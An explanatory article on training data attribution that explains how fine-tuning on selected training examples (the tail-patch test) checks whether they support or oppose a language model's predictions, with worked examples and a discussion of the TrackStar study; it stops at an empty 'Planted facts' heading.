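# Fine-tuning on selected training examples as a test of whether they support or undermine a model's predictions

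## Supporting and opposing training examples

Training data attribution estimates how responsible each training example is for a given behaviour of a machine-learning model. Engineers use it to find mislabelled data, to choose what to train on, and to trace a false or unwanted statement back to the texts behind it. An attribution method gives every training example a score. A score far from zero is a causal claim that the model would behave differently if that example were removed or given more weight. One way to check such a claim that takes little compute is to train the finished model a little more on the examples with the most extreme scores and see how the prediction changes.

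Training data attribution methods can select different texts for the same prediction, so the texts need to be tested. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve methods on language models. Methods that use different kinds of information (gradients, the model's internal states, word overlap) ranked the same training data quite differently. Jiao (2025), in *DATE-LM*, had earlier found that no method performed best on every task, and Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, still call finding the most influential data "a fundamental open problem".

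### What one example does to a model

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Large language models have billions of them. Training sets these numbers using a loss, which measures how badly the model's output fits an example. For classifiers and language models, the loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label or next words. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11.

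The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. A training step moves all the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $z$ is the training example, $\nabla L(z,\theta)$ is the gradient of its loss, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which scales the step. Real training uses batches of examples and optimisers that rescale the gradient, but the principle is the same. Pretraining, the long first phase of training a language model, repeats this step over an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning applies the same step to an already trained model, usually with far less data.

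All of a model's predictions share one set of parameters, so a step on one example changes the output for other inputs too. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, built an attribution method called TracIn on this fact. Write $q$ for the query, the input and output whose prediction someone wants explained. If the step is small, the query's loss changes by roughly

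$$L(q,\theta_{\text{new}}) - L(q,\theta) \approx -\eta\,\nabla L(q,\theta)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

The dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up the results. If the sum is positive, the step on $z$ lowers the query's loss and makes the query's output more probable; if it is negative, the output becomes less probable. Pruthi and colleagues compared this approximation with the true change in loss, step by step, in a small network for recognising handwritten digits, and found a correlation of 0.978. TracIn adds up these products over all the training steps that used $z$ or, in its practical version, over a few saved copies of the model.

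### Proponents and opponents

Pruthi and colleagues also introduced the terms "proponent", for a training example whose score indicates that it lowers the query's loss, and "opponent", for one whose score indicates that it raises the loss. Earlier work had used "helpful" and "harmful", which are awkward terms when the query is mislabeled.

A classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative might read "You will be glad when it is over" and wrongly predict positive. The query is that sentence together with the mistaken label. A training review such as "You will be glad you went", marked positive, is a likely proponent because it links the word "glad" to praise. "I was relieved when it ended", marked negative, is a likely opponent. Here the proponent supports an error that the opponent would help to correct. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) treat real sentiment queries the same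 way in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, computing the loss against the label the model chose, whether or not it was correct.

The same situation arises with language models, where the answer is open-ended. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) gave a model with 8 billion parameters the prompt "Victoria Park is located in the following country:" and it answered "United Kingdom". Their attribution method, TrackStar, gave the top rank to a web passage about the Victoria Park in the East End of London. The answer in the key was Australia, which also has a Victoria Park. A passage about the Australian park would be the obvious candidate for an opponent of "United Kingdom", and it would probably be a proponent if the query's output were "Australia". The labels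 always describe a training example in relation to a particular query.

"Likely" and "obvious" are guesses from reading the texts. The test is how fine-tuning changes the probability of the query's output. Fine-tuning reinforces a prediction if that probability rises, weakens it if the probability falls, and reverses it if another output becomes more probable. If the film classifier starts at 0.70 for "positive", a move to 0.80 strengthens the prediction, a move to 0.55 weakens it, and a move to 0.45 reverses it. With only two labels, the reversal point is exactly one half. A language model spreads its probability over thousands of possible continuations, so a small drop can reverse an answer if the runner-up was close, while a large drop can leave an answer in first place if the runner-up was far behind.

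### The leave-one-out effect

The classical measure of a training example's influence compares two models trained from the same starting point, one on all the data and the other on all the data except that example. The difference between their predictions for the query is the example's leave-one-out effect. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) made this effect central to attribution for modern neural networks, and most later methods are either designed to estimate it or defined in contrast to it.

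Han and colleagues made the comparison with groups of examples. They trained BERT, a language model small by present standards, on 10,000 examples of sentiment classification, scored every training example against each of 50 queries, deleted the 10 per cent with the highest supporting scores and retrained. The model's confidence in its original predictions dropped by 6.0 per cent on average. Deleting a random 10 per cent lowered it by 1.7 per cent. Deleting the strongest opponents raised confidence by only 0.17 per cent, with an uncertainty of 0.50, so on this task the evidence is good for the supporting examples and weak for the opposing ones. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, deleting supporters lowered confidence by 11.6 per cent and deleting opponents raised it by 2.0 per cent, again with a wide margin of uncertainty for the opponents.

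That experiment was feasible because the model was small and examples were deleted in blocks of a thousand. Measuring the leave-one-out effect of a single example takes one retraining. The model that Chang and colleagues studied went through 365 million passages twice in training, about 160 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) each time. Measuring the effect of every passage would therefore take 365 million complete training runs, for a model much smaller than today's largest. Chang and colleagues point out that pretraining "is expensive to perform even once". Testing only the ten top-ranked passages for one query would still take ten runs.

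Training involves chance, so two runs on identical data can produce different final models. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) list the random starting values of the parameters and the order of the batches among the causes. The effect of one passage among hundreds of millions is tiny compared with these differences, so measuring it requires averaging over many runs with the passage and many without.

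Pruthi and colleagues also raised a conceptual weakness of leave-one-out retraining, the classical standard. If the training set holds several near-copies of a text, as is common with web text, deleting one changes almost nothing because the model can still learn the same content from the others. Every copy then gets a leave-one-out effect near zero, although together they may be the whole reason for the prediction. The method therefore measures something narrower than where the model got its prediction from.

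### The influence-function formula

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect without any retraining. The idea comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang brought it to neural networks. Rather than delete the example $z$, imagine giving it slightly more weight in the average that training minimises, and work out how the best parameters would shift in response. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, write the result for any measured quantity $f$:

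$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta)$$

The last factor is the gradient of the training example's loss. It determines the direction in which extra weight on $z$ would push the parameters. The gradient is large for examples the model fits badly, so outliers tend to receive high scores, while examples the model fits almost perfectly tend to score near zero.

The middle factor is the inverse of the Hessian $H$, the table of second derivatives of the average training loss. The Hessian measures curvature, or how steeply the loss on the whole training set rises as the parameters move away from their current values. Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of the other training points. Extra weight on $z$ moves the parameters less where the curvature is high than where it is low, because the same move would raise the loss on the other examples more.

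The first factor, the query gradient, converts the parameter shift into a change in the measured quantity. The minus sign appears because training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss.

Below, $f$ is the log-probability of the query's output, so a positive score marks a proponent and a negative score marks an opponent. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) interprets the signs the same way. Koh and Liang, and Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, use the query's loss instead of $f$, which reverses the signs, so a negative score marks a helpful example. Multiplying the score by $-1/N$ gives an estimate of the effect of deleting $z$ from a training set of $N$ examples.

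A made-up model with two parameters shows how the Hessian can change whether a training example counts as a proponent or an opponent. Suppose the gradient of the query's loss is $(2, -1)$ and the gradient of the training example's loss is $(1, 0.5)$. Their dot product is $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$, so a single training step with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the query's loss by about 0.15, enough to raise a probability of 0.40 to about 0.46. By this measure, the example is a proponent. Now suppose the curvature is 4 for the first parameter and 0.25 for the second, with no interaction between them. The inverse Hessian multiplies the first product by 0.25 and the second by 4, which gives an influence score of $0.5 - 2 = -1.5$ and makes the example an opponent. The sign changes because the other training data keep the first parameter almost fixed, so once training has settled again, most of the movement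 is in the second parameter, where it raises the query's loss.

Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, then scored how much each training image helped or harmed its prediction on a test image of a 7. Every training image of a 7 appeared helpful when they left the Hessian out of the calculation, but many turned out to be harmful when they included it.

The derivation assumes a loss with a single lowest point and a model that has reached it. Large neural networks satisfy neither condition. Grosse and colleagues, who scaled the method to language models with 52 billion parameters, accept that the formula poorly matches leave-one-out retraining in such networks. They instead treat it as an estimate of how the trained model would respond to extra weight on the example while staying close to its current parameters and outputs. Wang and colleagues compared the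 scores with retraining on smaller models. With an improved treatment of the Hessian, they got rank correlations of around 0.5, or 0.6 after averaging over several trained models. Scores with correlations at this level are informative about the training data but wrong about many individual examples.

Computing attribution scores has become much easier. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several attribution methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters using four H200 graphics processors, though their speed tests scored only 512 training sequences per run and a real corpus holds many millions. The compute needed for retraining has not fallen nearly as much, so researchers can now produce far more scores than they can verify by retraining, the classical standard.

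### Training on the selected examples

The fine-tuning test is a substitute that requires less computation. Researchers record the probability that the finished model gives to the query's output, train the model a little further on the examples that the attribution method selected, and then record the probability again. It should rise if the examples are proponents and fall if they are opponents, and with enough opponents the prediction may reverse. Researchers then restore the saved parameters before the next test. In the smallest version, which Chang and colleagues call a tail-patch, the model trains for one step on one retrieved passage, which takes negligible computation compared with a pretraining run of 320 billion tokens.

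Koh and Liang used a similar shortcut in the founding work when they checked their formula on a convolutional network, a type of image classifier. To "retrain" the network without a given image, they removed the image and continued training for 30,000 steps from the finished model's parameters, rather than starting again from random ones.

Fine-tuning the finished model on an example measures the example's effect now, which may differ from its effect during the original training. An example may have mattered a great deal early in training and do almost nothing now, because once the model fits it closely, its gradient is near zero and another step on it hardly changes the parameters. Chang and colleagues suspect this of very common facts, which a model learns early. Conversely, fine-tuning on a newly written text could sharply raise the query's probability, even though that text had no part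 in making the model. Pruthi and colleagues note that their score is also well defined for an example outside the training set, as an estimate of the effect that training on it would have had. The fine-tuning test can therefore support an attribution only if an example's effect now reflects its effect during the original training, and the test result alone cannot establish that.

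## What one fine-tuning step measures

A tail-patch is one training step on one example. Its effect is simple enough to derive on paper, and the derivation explains why an example can clearly support a prediction but barely change it.

### The tail-patch procedure

Chang and colleagues use the tail-patch to grade attribution methods on factual prompts. Each query pairs a prompt, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", with a fixed target text, in this case "USA". The procedure has six steps.

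1. Compute the probability that the final checkpoint (the parameters saved at the end of pretraining) gives to the target after the prompt. If the target has several tokens, multiply their probabilities.
2. Score every candidate passage against the query with the attribution method and keep the top *k*, ten in the main experiments.
3. Take one training step on the first of these passages alone, with all the settings of pretraining unchanged.
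4. Compute the target's probability again and subtract the earlier value.
5. Restore the checkpoint and repeat for the other nine passages.
6. Average the ten changes, then average over all queries.

The result is the method's tail-patch score. A positive score means the retrieved passages make the target more probable on average. Grading one method on 5,415 queries takes 54,150 steps, but each step uses one passage, while a pretraining step used 1,024. Together, the passages would fill about 53 of the model's 187,000 pretraining batches.

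Scores depend heavily on *k*, so those with different *k* are not comparable. When Chang and colleagues ran TrackStar on a collection of Wikipedia sentences, the average rise was 1.90 percentage points for the top sentence alone and 0.90 for the top ten. Their averages for the top one, three, five and ten imply that the second and third sentences raised the target by about 1.15 points each, the fourth and fifth by 0.85, and the last five by 0.62. The ranking is therefore informative some way down the list. The procedure worked even though the sentences came from outside the model's training corpus.

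A tail-patch step differs from a pretraining step even when it uses the same settings. In pretraining, the optimiser averaged each passage's gradient with those of 1,023 others, while a tail-patch uses the gradient of one passage alone. Pruthi and colleagues credit each member of a batch of size $b$ with a share of $1/b$. By that accounting, and with plain gradient descent at the same learning rate, a tail-patch moves the model about a thousand times as far along the passage's gradient as the passage did when it appeared in pretraining. A score of one percentage point is therefore not an estimate of what the model gained from the passage during pretraining.

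### The first-order result

Let $B$ be the measured behaviour, for instance the target's probability or its logarithm. It can be any quantity that changes smoothly with the parameters $\theta$. For a step on example $z$ with learning rate $\eta$, the approximation behind TracIn extends from the query's loss to any such $B$, with a remainder $R$ that makes it exact:

$$B(\theta_{\text{new}}) - B(\theta) = -\eta\,\nabla B(\theta)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta) + R$$

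The first term is the first-order result. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) states it in this general form. The term is positive when the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions.

The remainder $R$ contains everything that the straight-line approximation leaves out. Its largest part is

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)^{\top}\,\nabla^2 B(\theta)\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

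where $\nabla^2 B$ is the table of second derivatives of the behaviour. This part measures how much $B$ curves along the direction of the step. Halving the learning rate halves the first-order term but quarters this one, so the approximation is good for small steps and poor for large ones. Li, Zhao and colleagues checked this on a simple classifier for small pictures of clothing. They took real steps with learning rates from 0.01 to 1 and compared the resulting ranking of training examples with the ranking by the first-order term. Agreement fell as the learning rate grew when $B$ was the query's loss. It stayed high when $B$ was the logit, the raw score that a classifier computes before turning it into a probability, because in their model the logit is a linear function of the parameters and has no curvature.

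The remainder also grows with the square of the length of the example's gradient. According to the first-order term, ranking passages by the plain product of gradients should find those with the largest tail-patch effects. But Chang and colleagues found that on the full training corpus this ranking tended to retrieve long, irrelevant passages that barely raised the target's probability, and that dividing out each gradient's length worked far better. They attribute the improvement to less noise in the ranking. Large remainders for passages with very long gradients may also have contributed to the plain product's poor results, and their experiment does not separate the two explanations.

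Neither term represents the rest of the training data. The influence function's inverse Hessian is absent because the other examples cannot pull the parameters back during a single step. In the clothing experiment, the rankings from one real step and from the inverse-Hessian formula were almost uncorrelated. A tail-patch is a direct check on methods that compare gradients, but a much less direct one on methods that predict the outcome of retraining.

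### A worked example

A logistic model with two weights is small enough to work through by hand. It multiplies each input number by its weight, adds the products to get the logit $s$, and gives label 1 the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Suppose the finished model has weights (0.5, 0.3) and predicts label 1 for the query input (1, 1). The logit is 0.8, so the probability of label 1 is 0.690.

For a training input $x$ with label $y$, the gradient of the loss is $(p_x - y)\,x$, where $p_x$ is the probability the model gives to label 1 for that input. Write $x_q$ for the query's input and $p_q$ for its probability of label 1. If $B$ is that probability, the first-order result becomes

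$$\Delta B \approx \eta \times p_q(1-p_q) \times (x_q\cdot x) \times (y - p_x)$$

Li, Zhao and colleagues split the result for neural networks into the same kinds of factors. The factor $p_q(1-p_q)$ is the query's responsiveness, or how fast its probability changes with its logit. The product $x_q\cdot x$ is the overlap between the two inputs. In a neural network, this becomes the overlap between the parameter changes that would alter the two outputs. The difference $y-p_x$ is the model's remaining error on the training example.

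The example (1, 0) has label 1. The model gives that label a probability of 0.622, so the error is 0.378. A step with $\eta = 1$ raises the first weight from 0.5 to 0.878. This raises the query's probability to 0.765, so the example is a proponent.

Starting again from the original weights, we fine-tune on the example (0, 1) with label 0. The model gives label 1 a probability of 0.574, so the error is −0.574. One step lowers the second weight from 0.3 to −0.274 and the query's probability to 0.556. The example is an opponent, but one step only weakens the prediction. A second step lowers the weight to −0.706 and the query's probability to 0.449, which reverses the prediction. The second step changes the weight less than the first because the size of the model's error on the example has shrunk to 0.432.

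The last step starts again from the original weights and trains on the example (10, 0) with label 1. The example's logit is 5, so the model already gives the correct label a probability of 0.993. The step raises the first weight by only 0.067.

| Step, with η = 1 | Overlap with query | Remaining error | Query's probability, first-order | Query's probability, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), label 1 | 1 | 0.378 | 0.771 | 0.765 |
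| (0, 1), label 0 | 1 | −0.574 | 0.567 | 0.556 |
| (0, 1), label 0, second step | 1 | −0.432 | 0.450 | 0.449 |
| (10, 0), label 1 | 10 | 0.007 | 0.704 | 0.704 |

The first-order prediction is slightly too high for the first three steps, whether the probability rises or falls. Above one half, the curve that turns logits into probabilities flattens as it rises, so an upward step raises the probability slightly less than predicted and a downward step lowers it slightly more. If $B$ were the logit, the first-order prediction would be exact in every row.

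### Saturation

The example (10, 0) has the same label as (1, 0) and ten times its overlap with the query, but fine-tuning on it raises the query's probability by only 0.014, compared with 0.075 for (1, 0). This smaller effect is due to saturation. The model already fits (10, 0) almost perfectly, so the example's error and gradient are both near zero.

A saturated example may still have contributed most to the model's prediction earlier in training. If the model had started with both weights at zero, it would have given the query a probability of 0.5, and one step on (10, 0) would have raised the first weight to 5 and the query's probability to 0.993. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that data that helped form an ability may add little once the model has learned from it.

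Pruthi and colleagues found some direct evidence of this in a digit classifier. Late in training, the loss flattened and the gradients became small. Scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training matched the scores for the whole run better than scores from the last checkpoint did. The evidence for large language models is less direct. Chang and colleagues used their method, TrackStar, to find passages that supported "Germany" as the home of the Munich Symphony Orchestra, and the top result was a recording credit for an orchestra in Amsterdam. That fits their suspicion about very common facts, in this case that Munich is in Germany. More generally, TrackStar retrieved fewer passages stating the fact when the fact was extremely common. But some of the most common "facts" in their data are artefacts, such as a prompt asking which country "City" is in, so saturation is probably only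 part of the explanation.

A tail-patch score near zero is therefore ambiguous. The example may have nothing to do with the query, or the model may have already learned it. Recording the model's loss on the example before the step helps to distinguish these cases. If the loss is high and the score is still near zero, the example probably has little to do with the query. If the loss is already close to zero, the score doesn't show whether the example contributed to the prediction earlier in training.

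The optimiser can also hide saturation. Adam, a common optimiser for language models, divides each entry of the gradient by a running average of that entry's past size. If researchers start Adam afresh for the test, it has no earlier gradients to average, so it divides each entry of the first gradient by that entry's own size. Every parameter with a nonzero gradient then moves by about the full learning rate, however small the gradient was. With a learning rate of 0.1, the examples (1, 0) and (10, 0) would both raise the first weight by 0.1 and the query's probability to 0.711, so the saturated example would look as influential as the fresh one. Restoring the optimiser's running averages along with the parameters largely avoids this.

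### Separate steps or one batch

Taking a separate step for each passage takes a lot of compute with large models, and several groups now put all *k* examples into one batch and take a single step. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2025) did this with the top 128 examples on a small language model. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) used batches of 8 for OLMo-3-7B and 48 for Apertus-70B, both open models.

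With plain gradient descent on the average loss, one step on a batch and the average of separate steps on its examples agree to first order, because the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients. They differ in the higher-order terms. In the worked example, one step on a batch of the proponent (1, 0) and the opponent (0, 1) lowers the query's probability by 0.021. Separate steps change it by +0.075 and −0.134, which average to −0.030. The first-order prediction is −0.021 in both cases. The batch result is closer to it because averaging the two gradients makes the step shorter.

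A single step on a batch doesn't measure each example's effect separately. A fall of 0.021 could come from one proponent and one stronger opponent, as here, or from two weak opponents. A list of supposed proponents that contains a few opponents can still get a positive batch score, and researchers can't tell from that score which examples to remove. Pruthi and colleagues faced the same problem when they defined TracIn. They had no obvious way to divide a batch's actual change in loss among its examples, so they divided the first-order approximation instead. Taking a separate step on each example gives one value per example, so researchers can inspect the spread even if they publish only the average.

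*LoRIF* also departs from the original hyperparameters, because the models' developers trained them with very large batches on thousands of processors, which a small group cannot reproduce for a test. *LoRIF* instead adjusts the learning rate and batch size by hand until a step changes the model noticeably without badly damaging it. The resulting learning rates are 0.00001 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.000003 for the larger one. This is a reasonable compromise for ranking attribution methods on the same model, but the size of the score depends on the tuning. The highest score in *LoRIF* was 0.99 per cent on OLMo and 0.39 per cent on Apertus. This gap is not evidence that attribution works better on OLMo, because the models, learning rates and batch sizes all differed.

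### Signed or absolute change

Berdoz and colleagues take one step on the top *k* examples together. Their score is the absolute value of the change in the query's likelihood, divided by the likelihood before the step. They ignore the direction of the change because they argue that in open-ended writing an influential example may raise or lower the likelihood of a generated sentence, so the score should capture how strongly the example and the sentence are coupled.

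The absolute change is a reasonable measure of sensitivity, but it does not distinguish support from opposition. In the logistic model, the proponent (1, 0) raises the query's probability by 11 per cent of its starting value and the opponent (0, 1) lowers it by 19 per cent. Without the signs, the scores are 11 and 19, so an attribution method that presented the opponent as the best evidence for the prediction would score higher. Berdoz and colleagues' attribution method also ranks training examples by an absolute change in loss, so its top examples may already include both proponents and opponents.

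Their results show some of the direction of change. A likelihood cannot fall by more than 100 per cent of its starting value, but it can rise by much more. On a model trained on literary texts, the top 20 examples from their method had an average score of 471 per cent, so some likelihoods must have risen steeply. Scores below 100 per cent do not show the direction. On a model trained on Wikipedia abstracts, TrackStar's top 20 scored 10.3 per cent and random examples scored 8.9 per cent, and either figure could represent rises, falls or both.

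Taking absolute values also makes noise look like influence. If random examples raise the measured value for some queries and lower it for others, the changes cancel in a signed average but add up in an absolute one. Random examples scored between 43 and 54 per cent on the literary model. These figures don't show whether random literary prose helped the model with its own sentences or merely disturbed it.

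### Probability or log-probability

For a single query, examples rank the same whether researchers record the change in probability or in its logarithm. Li, Zhao and colleagues prove this for any two measures where one always rises with the other. The choice matters once researchers average over queries with different starting probabilities. The next table shows the effect of the logit rise that (1, 0) produced, 0.378, on queries that start at different probabilities.

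| Probability before | Probability after | Change in probability | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.015 | +0.005 | +0.373 |
| 0.10 | 0.139 | +0.039 | +0.333 |
| 0.50 | 0.593 | +0.093 | +0.171 |
| 0.95 | 0.965 | +0.015 | +0.016 |

The change in probability is largest for targets that start in the middle of the probability range, and the change in log-probability is largest for those that start near zero. Suppose one attribution method finds an effective proponent only for a query whose target starts at a probability of 0.50, and another finds one only for a query whose target starts at 0.01. The first method will show a much larger average change in probability, but the second will show a larger average change in log-probability. Averaging probabilities can therefore hide progress on unlikely targets, while an average of log-probabilities can be dominated by targets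 that remain very unlikely after the step.

Papers do not always make clear which measure they use. The main text of *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* describes the tail-patch score as a rise in the probability of the target sequence, but its appendix describes a rise in log-probability. The reported scores reach 7.9 per cent for 512-token sequences. Even if the model gave every token a probability of one half, the sequence would have a probability of about $10^{-154}$, so the score cannot be a rise of 7.9 percentage points in plain probability. With long targets, only a logarithmic or relative measure gives usable numbers.

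### Right and wrong predictions

Chang and colleagues split their tail-patch results by whether the model had answered the prompt correctly. Fine-tuning on the sentences TrackStar selected raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.69 percentage points when the model was already right and by 1.42 when it was wrong.

TrackStar does not seem to find better sentences for the questions the model gets wrong. BM25, a search method that matches words without using the model, shows the same pattern, with 0.30 points for right answers and 0.66 for wrong ones. Sentences that the dataset lists as stating the fact gave 0.32 and 1.10, respectively. Chang and colleagues conclude that the probability of a correct answer is harder to raise because it is already high. In the logistic model, the query's responsiveness $p_q(1-p_q)$ is small when $p_q$ is close to 1. Saturation has the same effect, but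 it occurs when the model already fits the training example rather than the query.

The advantage for wrong predictions may be smaller, or may disappear, when the model gives the correct answer a probability close to 0. According to the formula, responsiveness is as small there as it is close to 1, so these answers should also be hard to raise in percentage points, though not in log-probability. The evaluation set probably contains few such cases. Chang and colleagues capped the number of facts that all three of their models got wrong at 100 in each of six frequency groups. The largest model got 1,592 facts wrong, so at least 992 of those were facts that a smaller model got right. For many of these errors, the largest model probably gave the correct answer a moderate probability, where responsiveness is highest.

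The overall score also depends on how many of the queries the model got wrong. Here it got about 29 per cent wrong, so TrackStar's scores of 0.69 on correct predictions and 1.42 on wrong ones average to 0.90. If half the predictions had been wrong, the same method on the same model would have scored about 1.06. A stronger model that answers more of the prompts correctly would tend to get a lower tail-patch score, even if the attribution method worked equally well on it.

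## Texts that state a fact and texts that raise its probability

A training text can support a prediction in two ways. It may state or imply the prediction, so that a reader could cite it as evidence, or it may make the model more likely to produce the prediction, whatever the text is about. A fine-tuning test measures only the second kind of support, and the texts with the largest effects often neither state nor imply the prediction.

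Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) name the two kinds of support in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Corroborative attribution looks for texts that state or imply the output. These texts can come from outside the training data, and they corroborate the output whichever model produced it. Contributive attribution looks for training texts that affected the model, judged by comparing it with a model trained without them. If a model gives the Moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres, an astronomy page written after training ended can corroborate that answer but cannot have contributed to it.

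Worledge and colleagues also distinguish a change in the loss on an output from a change in its meaning. If a model trained without some text answered "3,475,000 meters", its loss on the original wording might be quite different, but the answer would mean the same. The tail-patch, which is one training step on one retrieved text, has the same weakness because it tracks a fixed target string. A step that only teaches the model to write "USA" rather than "United States" counts as support for the fact.

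### The TrackStar study

For each of 5,415 queries, Chang and colleagues retrieved ten texts, checked whether any of them stated the queried fact, and measured how much a tail-patch on each one raised the probability of the correct answer. The queries come from T-REx, a collection of facts that software extracted from Wikipedia, each linking two entities by a relation such as "country" or "native language". The model had 8 billion parameters and had trained only on C4, a large scrape of English web pages.

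The search covered 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts and all 365 million passages in C4. T-REx marks which of the Wikipedia sentences state which facts. C4 has no such marks, so another language model judged whether a passage stated the fact. In a check by hand, the judging model wrongly accepted 13 per cent and wrongly rejected 11 per cent.

The table compares TrackStar with BM25 keyword search and with Gecko, a model that matches texts by meaning. The rises are in percentage points.

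| Texts chosen by | Wikipedia: facts with a stating text in the top ten | Wikipedia: average rise | C4: facts with a stating text in the top ten | C4: average rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx marks | all | 0.52 | – | – |
| BM25 | 77.3% | 0.41 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 79.4% | 0.31 | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 49.6% | 0.90 | 51.5% | 2.11 |

Fine-tuning on sentences that state a fact raises its probability, but fine-tuning on the texts TrackStar selects raises it more, even though for half the facts none of the ten selected texts states the fact. On C4, the passages TrackStar selects raise the probability about two and a half times as much as those BM25 selects.

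The averages over ten texts are not quite comparable, because T-REx marks only 2.5 stating sentences per fact on average. Using one text per fact avoids this problem and gives similar results: 0.89 points for a stating sentence, 0.81 for BM25's first choice and 1.90 for TrackStar's. When Chang and colleagues reworded the prompts in two ways, TrackStar's score was still at least twice BM25's each time, at 1.16 against 0.57 and 0.79 against 0.22.

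The comparison favours TrackStar in one respect, because TrackStar and the tail-patch both use gradients at the model's final parameters and BM25 does not. The results are good evidence that whether a text states a fact does not determine how much it raises that fact's probability in this model, but weaker evidence that TrackStar finds the texts the model learned from.

The Wikipedia results cannot show which texts taught the model the facts, because Chang and colleagues did not draw those candidates from the training corpus. Websites copy Wikipedia, so C4 may well contain some of the same sentences, but Chang and colleagues do not report the overlap. The scores of 0.52, 0.41 and 0.90 measure how training on these sentences next would affect the model. In the C4 search, every candidate was a training text, so the top passages could have helped teach the model the facts, but the tail-patch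 still measures their effect on the finished model.

### Why dividing out the gradient's length helps

On C4, ranking passages by the plain product of gradients did very badly, although the first-order formula favours it. The top ten passages raised the target's probability by only 0.04 points, compared with 1.95 when each gradient's length was divided out. A similar comparison on Wikipedia gave 0.35 and 0.65. Chang and colleagues call the improvement "somewhat surprising", since a tail-patch does not penalise a passage for disturbing the model's other predictions. They attribute the improvement to less noise.

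Compression is one likely source of the noise. Nobody can store billions of gradient entries for each of 365 million passages, so TrackStar uses a random projection to shrink each gradient to 65,536 numbers. Even then the index takes up 87 terabytes. A random projection to $d$ numbers adds an error to the product of two gradients, with a typical size of roughly

$$\frac{\lVert g_q\rVert\,\lVert g_z\rVert}{\sqrt{d}}$$

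where $\lVert g_q\rVert$ and $\lVert g_z\rVert$ are the lengths of the query's gradient and the passage's gradient. With $d = 65{,}536$, that is 1/256 of the two lengths multiplied together, so passages with long gradients get large errors.

Suppose the gradients of the query and a relevant passage both have length 1, and their true product is 0.05. An unrelated passage's gradient has length 20 and a true product of zero with the query's, but the error is typically about 20/256, or 0.08. In a large corpus, many such passages will outrank the relevant one by chance. Dividing by length leaves the relevant passage at 0.05 and shrinks the typical error on the unrelated one to 0.004. Chang and colleagues also found that scores for the 8-billion-parameter model were still improving with $d$ when they reached their storage limit, which fits this explanation.

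The optimiser may matter too. Chang and colleagues used Adafactor, which in its standard form caps the size of each update. The cap probably applies to many tail-patch steps, because one passage's gradient is usually much larger than an average over 1,024 passages. When it applies, passages move the parameters about equally far and differ mainly in direction, and the normalised score compares directions. Chang and colleagues did not test this.

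### What the other texts do

For facts of moderate frequency, whose two entities appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages of C4, close to 40 per cent of TrackStar's proponents state the fact. About another 40 per cent at least partly match one entity's name.

Many of these partial matches seem to strengthen a general association that makes the right answer a good guess. The model correctly completes "Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of" with "Addis Ababa". The text TrackStar ranks first is a biography of a different Alemayehu, a professor in California who campaigned for human rights in Ethiopia. The second is a comment thanking someone for a song with both "Addis Ababa" and "Alemayehu" in the title. Either text could strengthen the link between an Ethiopian first name and the country's capital.

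Other passages match the relation or the answer rather than the name. For "Disneyland is named after", the top passage states that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. When the model wrongly answers that the word "Présent" is English, one of the top proponents is a web page that repeats "this entry is only available in English" over and over. Such a page could raise the probability of "English" as the answer to almost any question about language.

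Some passages support the answer indirectly. For example, the top proponent for Dutch as the native language of the poet Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema says that he was born in Amsterdam. A few passages have no visible connection to the answer, such as a podcast about comics for the prompt asking where Cadillac was formed. Chang and colleagues suspect that long or repetitive passages can score highly because many slight similarities add up.

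These are interpretations of individual passages. If a passage raises the probability of an answer through a general association, a training step on it should also make that answer more likely for similar prompts about other people or places. Chang and colleagues did not measure this. They found that TrackStar ranked passages that state the fact higher as models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters and trained on more text, so the gap between the two kinds of support may be smaller in today's much larger models.

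Chang and colleagues looked for proponents of the 1,592 answers that the largest model got wrong. Only 7.1 per cent of the retrieved passages stated the wrong answer, and many of those answers were acceptable. For example, the model answered "actor" for Ricky Gervais where the answer key had "comedian". An engineer who searches the training data for text that states a model's error will often find none, because the model produced the answer from partial information.

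### Planted facts

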